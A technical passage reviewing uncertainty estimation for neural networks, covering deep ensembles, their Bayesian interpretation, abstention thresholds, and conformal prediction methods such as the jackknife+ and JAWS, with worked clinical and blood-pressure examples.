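Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had the same overall Brier score. For each test image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer test set collected in the same way. Both approaches helped on largely the same images, so an ensemble's spread partly measures how much a bigger network would improve the prediction.

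Finally, they examined robustness using 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on ordinary images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite well, and ensembles followed the same trend. The ensembles were more accurate on shifted images because they were more accurate in general. The trend also held for ensembles of mixed architectures and for Monte Carlo dropout.

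These findings weaken the idea that disagreement gives ensembles a special ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, since it isn't always easy to find and train one larger network that matches an ensemble. Most of the shifts they tested were fairly mild, with the same classes in new or corrupted photographs. They did not test inputs that break a pattern in the training data, such as a collapsed lung without a drain, where networks can each be confident and still disagree.

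Dwaracherla and colleagues' objection to judging predictions one at a time also applies to these tests. More recent evidence is mixed. In Manchingal and colleagues' experiments with language-model adapters, disagreement helped to detect replaced passages but not wrong answers. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes ensembles of five as common practice, with diminishing returns beyond that. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results on ImageNet, for example, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. However, the survey lists the work of Abe and colleagues as a caution against treating ensembles as the gold standard.

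### When more disagreement makes an ensemble worse

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether training ensemble members to disagree more improves the ensemble. Across 574 ensembles, they found that it mostly harms large networks.

One of their four training methods minimises

$$\ell(\bar p, y) + (1+\gamma)\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \ell(p_m, y) - \ell(\bar p, y)\Big).$$

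The expression in the large brackets is the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, and it grows as the members disagree more. With $\gamma = 0$, the formula reduces to the members' average loss, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. A negative $\gamma$ reduces the penalty for disagreement, and a positive one increases it.

Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. For large networks, it made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, strongly encouraging disagreement ($\gamma=-0.9$) lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Discouraging disagreement was harmless or helpful in 74% of 149 cases with large networks, but it hurt more than half of the small-network ensembles.

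This happens because large classifiers get most inputs right with high confidence. If every member already gives the right class a probability near 1, members can disagree more only if some become less certain or wrong. The training methods could not confine the extra disagreement to inputs the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Numerical predictions have no such limit, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and large regression ensembles sometimes benefited from the extra disagreement.

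The same reasoning helps explain why bootstrapping makes large classifiers less accurate, since it also makes the ensemble members more varied but individually weaker. This reasoning doesn't show whether the bootstrap gives a good reliability score.

### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Bayesian methods average predictions over a posterior, and a deep ensemble averages them over a few trained networks. Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are a Bayesian method.

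Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles are approximately Bayesian. With the usual priors, most of the posterior's probability should lie near weights that fit the data well, and separate training runs find such weights in several places. A Laplace approximation covers only one of those places, even if it does so accurately. The claim is hard to check because the exact posterior can't be computed in practice. Jordahn and colleagues report that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the standard method for sampling from it, needed more than 60 million passes through the data for some of its runs on CIFAR-10. Even then, other researchers doubted that it had explored the whole posterior.

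Wild and colleagues analysed an idealised model of training and reached a different conclusion. In that model, independently trained networks don't sample from the posterior for a fixed prior. They would have to be trained jointly, with a term that pushes them apart. Another remedy, which the 2026 survey attributes to Pearce and colleagues, is to draw a random set of weights from the prior for each network and penalise the network for moving away from it.

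The comparison of spreads by Abe and colleagues is evidence against treating deep ensembles as literally Bayesian. They show that exact Bayesian inference gives a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs even after allowing for noise, but the deep ensembles did not. They neither accept nor reject the view that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging, but they conclude that the approximation is biased and that the members should not count as true posterior samples.

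The strongest claim in favour comes from Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*. Empirical Bayes is a family of methods that learn the prior from the data, and one way to do so is to choose the prior $\pi$ that maximises the marginal likelihood

$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\pi}\big[p(D\mid\theta)\big].$$

The argument has three steps.

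1. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If any prior is allowed, the best ones therefore put all their probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible.
2. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. All the weights that such a prior allows have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior.
3. A deep ensemble gives probability $1/M$ to each of $M$ networks. If every one of them reaches the maximum likelihood, the ensemble is one of these priors, and also its own posterior. Averaging over its members is then exact Bayesian averaging.

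Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who held the prior fixed.

The proof is correct, but it justifies less than the title suggests. It also applies to an ensemble of one network, or of five identical ones. In the example of the lung and the drain, every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the data perfectly. Five copies of the pair (0.5, 0.5) all predict 0.5 for the patient without a drain, so they show no spread. A mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives predictions of 1 and 0 for the same patient. Both ensembles satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not determine how much spread is right. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors may be optimal, and that these priors are arguably too strong because the data no longer change them.

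Real training also doesn't quite meet the conditions. Early stopping and penalties on large weights keep networks away from the maximum likelihood, and a classifier that can separate its training classes perfectly has no maximum unless something limits the size of its weights. The Bayesian label changes little for someone who needs a reliability score, because neither side's argument shows that the spread of five networks has the right size for a particular input.

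### Costs and evidence side by side

Except where noted, the computation listed in this table is for one model and one input, and is in addition to ordinary training and prediction. RUE and local ensembles also need enough memory to store the Hessian or the eigenvectors along which the loss curves most.

| Method | Training cost | Scoring cost | What the score captures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
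| Deep ensemble | One full run per member, usually five | One pass per member | Training randomness | Best average rank with 10 or 20 members in Jordahn and colleagues' tests |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | One full run per resample | One pass per resample | Data variability and training randomness together | Less accurate than deep ensembles in all seven of Hauptvogel and Igel's comparisons |
| One larger network | One longer run | One longer pass | Ordinary confidence only, with no spread | Matched ensembles of similar accuracy in Abe and colleagues' tests |
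| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | Many passes | Variation around one solution, set by the dropout rate | Lower NLL than RUE on all eight regression data sets, with more training data on four |
| SWAG | 25 to 100 extra passes through the data in Jordahn and colleagues' tests, plus tuning | Many passes, 200 in the same tests | Variation around one solution | Best average rank for a single network |
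| Last-layer Laplace | None, but needs the last layer's Hessian and a tuned prior | One pass, then many samples of the last layer | Curvature and prior, for the last layer only | Helps one network, but usually not an ensemble of ten or more |
| RUE | None, but needs the Hessian and the training gradients | One pass per simulated resample, or one gradient with the formula | Data variability around one solution | Best of four scores at finding large errors on most of Schulam and Saria's data sets, with no deep ensemble in the test |
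| Local ensemble | None, but needs the steepest Hessian eigenvectors | One gradient and one dot product per eigenvector | Underdetermination near one solution | Correlations of 0.50 to 0.87 with the spread across seeds, but mixed results on photographs |

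## Testing a score and turning it into a threshold or an interval

How well a score works depends on the network, the data and the settings, so published results are only a rough guide to its performance elsewhere. A user can test the score in five steps before relying on it.

1. Compare the score with a few real refits. For RUE, retrain the network on ten or twenty bootstrap samples, and for a local ensemble, retrain it from different seeds. A low correlation between the score and the spread of the refitted predictions means that the approximation has failed. A high correlation with the wrong size means that the score can rank predictions but can't serve as an error bar.
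2. Hide something known. Remove a region or a combination of features from the training data, retrain, and score the missing cases. The score fails if these cases look as reliable as ordinary ones although the network gets many more of them wrong.
3. Measure error detection. Calculate the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, first on ordinary held-out data and then on shifted data. An AUROC that falls to about 0.5 on the shifted data is a failure. Pooling the two sets can hide it, because a score that only recognises shifted inputs will seem to find errors if most errors are there.
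4. Compare the score with simpler ones, namely the softmax probability (the probability a classifier gives its chosen class) and the distance to the nearest training example. The score fails if it doesn't beat them, or if it can't separate right from wrong among predictions with similar softmax probabilities.
5. Change the damping, the number $m$ of removed eigenvectors and the seed, and count how many of the highest-scored cases stay the same. Two random choices of 200 cases from 1,000 share 40 on average. An overlap near 40 would mean that the settings determine which predictions the user distrusts.

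In the first step, even a perfect score will not reach a correlation of 1, because a few refits measure the spread imprecisely. If the true spreads typically differ from their middle value by a factor of about 1.6, ten refits limit the correlation to about 0.90 and twenty to about 0.95. For classifiers, log-odds are better to compare than probabilities, where the factor $p(1-p)$ makes any two scores look alike.

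### Hiding part of the data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) runs the second and third steps on seven engineering data sets. It compares 12 methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout but not RUE or local ensembles, at three levels of difficulty. The first level is a random split. In the second, more of the test data comes from one end of a physical variable's range, but it still overlaps the training data. In the third, the training and test data do not overlap in five of the data sets. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete.

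On the random split, the deep ensemble's 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time on average, but at the third level they contained it 60% of the time. Their width still had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the error, so the ensemble ranked its predictions fairly well but greatly underestimated its errors.

Decision-tree methods failed in another way. On a data set of simulated buildings, the models trained on buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25% and then predicted heating loads for those with 40%. One forest predicted an average load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the same as it had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Only 2% of its intervals contained the true value.

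Most users cannot retrain a large commercial model on part of its data, but they can remove information from its inputs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini became only slightly less confident about videos when given a third as many frames.

Ordinary validation data are a poor guide for choosing a score's settings. Lawal and colleagues tuned their methods on validation data similar to the training set. The gains on these data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the gains on a random test set and 0.40 with those at the second level, but 0.04 with those at the third. One method used a Gaussian process, whose kernel determines how fast the uncertainty grows away from the data, much as damping does in a Laplace score. Choosing the kernel on validation data lowered this method's coverage from 100% to 54% on one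 hidden region and raised it from 25% to 72% on another. It is therefore safer to choose the damping or $m$ on one hidden region and check the choice on a different one.

### A clinical test of simpler checks

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, review ways to judge single predictions in medicine. They favour two checks that don't use the model's own uncertainty. Under the density principle, a prediction is reliable only if the patient resembles the training patients. Under the local fit principle, the model must also have been accurate on the training patients most like the new patient. Similarly, RUE's score rises when similar training examples are scarce or poorly fitted, but RUE measures similarity through the network's gradients.

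For the density check, Nicora and colleagues draw borders for each feature from the training data and calculate

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{m_x}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $m_x$ is the number whose value for this patient falls outside the borders. For local fit, they calculate the model's accuracy on the nearest neighbours. A prediction has to pass both checks.

The test used records from intensive care. A random forest trained only on male patients predicted whether 3,166 patients, about 72% of them women, would die in hospital. It made 477 errors, 447 of which were deaths it failed to predict. The table compares the two checks with a threshold on the forest's own uncertainty.

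| Method | Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Correctly predicted deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and local fit | 1,424 (45%) | 0 | 8 |
| Forest's uncertainty | 2,139 (68%) | 129 | 0 |

The density and local fit checks look far better, but they also rejected many more patients, and their published counts leave out ten of the missed deaths. A stricter threshold on the forest's uncertainty would have removed some of the 129 errors too, so a fair comparison needs equal rejection rates. Almost all the predictions that both methods accepted were of survival, which makes the methods less useful to a doctor who wants to know which patients are in danger.

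Neither method rejected predictions for women much more often than those for men. The two checks accepted 44% of the predictions for women and 47% of those for men, and the uncertainty threshold accepted 66% and 70%. These small differences may be reasonable, because the forest was only slightly less accurate on women.

The density check examines each feature separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of values. An X-ray with a collapsed lung and no drain would pass, because both values are common in the training data. Nicora and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is a reason to test with a hidden correlation as well as a hidden region.

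### A threshold for abstaining

A user can turn a score into a decision rule by rejecting every prediction whose score is above a threshold and passing it to a person or a slower method. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and gets 100 of them wrong, and the 200 predictions with the highest scores include 60 of those errors. Rejecting those 200 leaves 40 errors among 800 predictions, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

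To find such a threshold:

1. Score a labelled set that played no part in training or in choosing the settings.
2. Sort the predictions by score. For each possible threshold, calculate the share rejected and the error rate among the rest.
3. Choose the threshold that meets the required error rate, or the one that rejects as many cases as people have time to review.
4. Check it on a second labelled set, because the chosen threshold will tend to look better than it is on the set used to choose it.

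The 5% is only an estimate. With 40 errors among 800 predictions, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 3.5% and 6.5%.

Costs can also set the threshold. If an accepted error costs as much as ten reviews, it makes sense to reject any prediction with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the example, 30% of the rejected predictions are wrong, but the error rate is probably lower just above the threshold, and a small change in the threshold affects only the predictions near it.

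*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares models that can abstain with a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a model has accuracy $a$ and accepts a share $c$ of its predictions, the best possible accuracy on the accepted predictions is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ otherwise. In the example, a perfect ordering could accept 800 predictions without an error, and random rejection would leave the accuracy at 90%. The score raises it to 95%, which is half of the possible gain.

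They attribute the shortfall to noisy labels, a model that is too simple, wrong ordering of the predictions, small samples, and imperfections such as shift in the data. Only a better score can fix the ordering, because rescaling leaves it unchanged. For example, doubling every RUE score and the threshold would reject the same predictions. Correcting the size of a score therefore matters for error bars but not for abstention.

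### Thresholds after a shift

A threshold fixes a value of the score, not an error rate. The threshold in the example rejects 60% of the wrong predictions and 16% of the correct ones. Suppose a shift raises the number of errors from 100 to 300 per 1,000 predictions. The table shows the results if the threshold still rejects 60% and 16%, and if the score no longer distinguishes wrong predictions from correct ones, so that the threshold rejects 20% of both.

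| Situation | Errors | Predictions rejected | Errors rejected | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 100 | 200 | 60 | 5% |
| After, score still works | 300 | 289 | 180 | 17% |
| After, score no longer works | 300 | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The error rate more than triples even when the score works as well as before. In the last row, the number of rejections hasn't changed, so a user who monitors only that number would miss the increase. Labelling a random sample of accepted predictions would reveal it. A sample of 200 would contain about 10 errors before the shift and 34 or 60 after it.

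Something like the last row can happen with a model's own confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained networks for satellite images on increasingly degraded inputs. On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. This gain shrank to zero as the degradation grew. For the most overconfident networks, rejection eventually lowered accuracy because the rejected predictions were more accurate than the accepted ones. Including distance from the training data in the score may help. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* cites work by Heng and Soh in which scores that combined this distance with the model's outputs were more robust to shift.

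### From a spread to an interval

The spread of a prediction measures how much the prediction itself would vary. An interval for the outcome must also allow for noise and for bias, which the spread does not measure. The clinic's five blood-pressure readings (120, 124, 128, 132 and 136) show the difference. Their average has a standard error of 2.8, so two standard errors either side give a range of about 122 to 134. Two of the five readings, 120 and 136, lie outside that range. With 500 readings the standard error would fall to about 0.3, but individual readings would vary as much as before.

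Split conformal prediction turns a score into an interval by measuring errors on held-out cases. Let $s(x)$ be the score and $\sigma^2$ an estimate of the noise variance, and set $u(x) = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2(x)}$. The procedure for an error rate of $\alpha$ has four steps.

1. Keep $n$ labelled cases out of training and out of all tuning.
2. For each one, calculate the relative error $R_i = |y_i - \hat y(x_i)|/u(x_i)$.
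3. Find $q$, the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these values. With 999 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 900th.
4. For a new input, give the interval $\hat y(x) \pm q\,u(x)$.

The interval contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one population. This holds even if the score is useless, but the interval's width is then uninformative about the individual case.

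*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which $s^2(x)$ is the Laplace variance. On six standard data sets with a 90% coverage target, its intervals were only 1% to 11% narrower on average than conformal intervals of constant width, with about the same coverage.

### What coverage promises

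Coverage is an average over cases. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs, 900 have been treated with drains and 100 are untreated. If the intervals contain the true value for every treated patient and miss it for every untreated one, coverage is exactly 90%. A 90% interval therefore doesn't mean that a particular patient's value has a 90% chance of lying inside it, let alone that the prediction is correct.

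Lawal and colleagues measured this kind of gap at their second level of difficulty, where the deep ensemble's 95% intervals covered 91% of cases on average but 81% in the worst subgroup. Constant-width conformal intervals covered 89% on average and 79% in the worst subgroup. Coverage is therefore worth checking separately in each important group, although estimates from small groups are imprecise.

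The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible held-out sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of coverage for a particular set. With a 90% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points for 99 held-out cases and 1 point for 999.

The coverage guarantee can fail without any shift if cases are related. Lawal and colleagues used data on jet engines, with many measurements from each engine. When they held out random measurements, the model had already seen the same engines in training, so its errors looked too small. Holding out whole engines instead raised the coverage of constant-width intervals on new engines from 90% to 96%.

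### The jackknife+

Split conformal prediction loses the held-out cases for training. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, avoid this by using leave-one-out models. Let $R_i = |y_i - \hat y_{(-i)}(x_i)|$ be the error on example $i$ of the model trained without it. The interval is

$$\Big[\,q^-_\alpha\big\{\hat y_{(-i)}(x) - R_i\big\},\;\; q^+_\alpha\big\{\hat y_{(-i)}(x) + R_i\big\}\Big],$$

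where $q^-_\alpha$ is the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th smallest of the $n$ values and $q^+_\alpha$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest.

The clinic's readings give the following values.

| Reading left out | Average of the others | Error | Average minus error | Average plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 130 | 10 | 120 | 140 |
| 124 | 129 | 5 | 124 | 134 |
| 128 | 128 | 0 | 128 | 128 |
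| 132 | 127 | 5 | 122 | 132 |
| 136 | 126 | 10 | 116 | 136 |

With $\alpha = 1/6$, the interval runs from 116, the smallest value in the fourth column, to 140, the largest in the fifth. The older jackknife interval is centred on the full average and doesn't account for how the average changes when a value is left out. It gives $128 \pm 10$, or 118 to 138.

The jackknife+ guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$ for exchangeable data, whatever the model, provided that the training procedure treats all examples alike. In the example this is 67%, against a target of 83%. To prove the bound, we add the new case to the data and hold a tournament among the $n+1$ cases. For each pair, we train a model on all the other cases, and the case with the larger error wins. If the interval misses the true value, the new case has won at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ of its games. Any case with that many wins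 has lost fewer than $\alpha(n+1)$. Every game between two such cases adds a loss to one of them, so there must be fewer than $2\alpha(n+1)$ such cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the chance that it has that many wins is below $2\alpha$.

Barber and colleagues constructed examples in which the jackknife+'s coverage falls almost to $1-2\alpha$, and others in which the older jackknife has no coverage. In practice, both methods usually come close to $1-\alpha$. A more conservative variant, the jackknife-minmax, guarantees $1-\alpha$ but tends to give intervals that are too wide.

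Training randomness harms the jackknife+ interval less than the jackknife variance formula, because the interval uses quantiles instead of adding up $n$ small shifts. But the interval's width may hardly vary between inputs. In a stable model with thousands of training examples, leaving one out barely moves any prediction, so almost all of the width comes from the errors $R_i$, which are the same for every new input. The jackknife+ then provides coverage, but the user still needs a separate score to rank predictions.

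Training $n$ networks is rarely possible, but two variants need far fewer. CV+ divides the data into $K$ parts and trains $K$ networks, each without one part. It guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha-\sqrt{2/n}$, which for 50,000 examples is 0.6 percentage points below $1-2\alpha$. The second variant, from *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (Kim, Xu and Barber, 2020), reuses a bootstrapped ensemble. About 37% of bootstrap samples omit any given example, so in an ensemble of 50 networks about 18 were trained without it and can together replace the leave-one-out model. This requires no further training and again guarantees coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$, on the technical condition that the number of networks is drawn at random. Any accuracy lost through bootstrapping makes the intervals wider.

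### The discriminative jackknife

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, use the jackknife+ formula but estimate the leave-one-out networks from a single trained one. Their approximation goes beyond the first-order influence functions of RUE. Leaving out example $i$ changes its weight in the average loss by $-1/n$, so a Taylor series for the fitted weights gives

$$\hat\theta_{(-i)} \approx \hat\theta - \frac1n\,\mathcal I^{(1)}_i + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,\mathcal I^{(2)}_i - \dots,$$

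where $\mathcal I^{(k)}_i$ is the $k$-th derivative of the fitted weights with respect to the weight of example $i$. (The published algorithm subtracts every term, which contradicts the paper's own series and is presumably a slip.) Each derivative follows from the lower ones and the inverse Hessian.

In the three-point example used for RUE, higher-order terms bring the estimate for the third point closer to the true effect of 0.090. The estimate is 0.032 to first order, 0.053 to second order and 0.066 to third order. The third point supplies $9/14$ of the curvature, so each term is $9/14$ of the one before, and the full series adds up to the true effect. In a large data set one example supplies a much smaller share of the curvature, so a few terms should be enough.

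The $1-2\alpha$ guarantee holds only as the number of terms goes to infinity, and only if the series then gives the network that training without the example would have produced. A network whose loss has many minima may not meet that condition. Alaa and van der Schaar used two terms. On an artificial curve, first-order intervals had the same width everywhere, and adding the second term widened them where data were scarce. Intervals should widen there, but such a large change from the second term also suggests that the series may not have converged.

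They then tested small networks with 100 hidden units on four regression data sets. The table gives the percentage of test values that fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them.

| Method | Yacht | Housing | Energy | Kin8nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative jackknife | 95.9 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 93.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 70.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 89.9 |
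| Deep ensemble | 0.0 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 21.8 |

The discriminative jackknife always reached the target, but its intervals were wider than necessary on housing and energy. The comparison with deep ensembles is weak because the ensemble seems to have been badly trained. Its typical error on yacht was about 18, compared with the 1.58 reported by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Alaa and van der Schaar also measured how well interval width identified the largest tenth of errors, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The jackknife scored higher than dropout on yacht (0.87 against 0.67) and Kin8nm (0.88 against 0.83), but lower on housing (0.80 against 0.86) and energy (0.77 against 0.84).

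The method's computation grows in proportion to the number of examples times the number of weights. Alaa and van der Schaar call this the main limitation and say it restricts the method to relatively small networks.

Tailor and colleagues instead use influence to estimate how the network would change if the new case were added to the training set with each possible label, and keep the labels that would not look unusual. On the yacht data, the resulting 90% intervals were 38% narrower than split conformal ones and covered 87% of cases. Coverage was too low on some larger data sets, including one about proteins, where it was 87.5%. The approximation does not guarantee coverage, although a variant that uses held-out data does.

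### Reweighting for a shift in inputs

The jackknife+ guarantee fails if new cases come from another population. Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022), in *JAWS*, extend it to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. (Saria is also a co-author of the RUE paper.) They give each training example a weight equal to the likelihood ratio $w(x)$, which is how common such an input is in the new population divided by how common it was in training. For a new input $x$, the weights become shares of a total:

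$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The interval is the jackknife+ interval with weighted quantiles, and the share $p_{n+1}$ counts as an infinitely large error.

Suppose 80 of 100 training patients are under 65, but only half the patients at a new hospital are. The weights are $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for younger patients and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for older ones, so each older patient's error counts four times as much. These uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, from 100 to 64. If only one training patient had been 65 or older, the share $p_{n+1}$ for a new older patient would be a third. This exceeds $\alpha = 0.1$, so the interval would be infinite, which amounts to abstaining.

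With the correct weights, coverage is again guaranteed to be at least $1-2\alpha$. This requires the user to know the likelihood ratio at every training input and every new one, and every kind of new input must have had some chance of appearing in training. Unlabelled inputs from the new population are enough to estimate the ratio, but not to check whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. For example, if a new treatment improves survival among patients with the same records, reweighting those records won't correct the intervals.

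Prinster and colleagues created shifts of known form in five data sets and trained on 200 examples from each. The weighted intervals reached the 90% coverage target on all five, for both neural networks and random forests, and were generally narrower than those of the jackknife-minmax. They report similar results with estimated weights. A faster version, JAWA, replaces the refits with influence functions of first to third order, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of many examples or many orders. On three of the data sets, JAWA was the only influence-based method that consistently came near the target.

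Under these shifts, the old and new inputs still overlapped. Lawal and colleagues tested a related weighted method on harder shifts. At the third level of shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average. It gave finite intervals for only 3% of the older concrete, and 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. At the second level, they could calculate the exact weights for six data sets, and using them raised the abstention rate from 26% to 28%. Small effective samples, rather than errors in the weights, were therefore the main cause of abstention at that level.

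The same method can estimate the probability that an error stays within a tolerance chosen in advance. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a radiation dose that must be within about 10% of the best one. The method finds the largest interval that fits inside the tolerance and uses its coverage as the estimate. In the clinic example, the interval from 116 to 140 just fits within a tolerance of 12 either side of 128, so the estimated probability is 83%, with a worst case of 67%. A user who has to accept or reject a prediction can apply this probability more directly than an interval.

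### The Bayesian bootstrap and conformal prediction

Gibson's RUE-like method, which tunes the concentration of its Dirichlet weights on held-out data, also aims at coverage. The paper calls this Bayesian conformal prediction, but the method has no step like the choice of $q$ in split conformal prediction, and Gibson leaves finite-sample guarantees to future work.

On ten simulated test functions with a 90% target, Gibson's method averaged 86% coverage, ranging from 70% to 97.5%. A Bayesian neural network fitted by Monte Carlo sampling also averaged 86%. (The paper's text gives about 55% for the network, which contradicts its table.) Gibson's method had the better average log score ($-2.22$ against $-2.56$, where higher is better), but the Bayesian network scored higher on seven of the ten functions.

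A second held-out set would provide the missing guarantee. After choosing the concentration on the first set, the user can use the bootstrap spread as $s(x)$ and run the four steps of split conformal prediction on the second. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ for exchangeable cases, even if the influence functions approximate the refits poorly.
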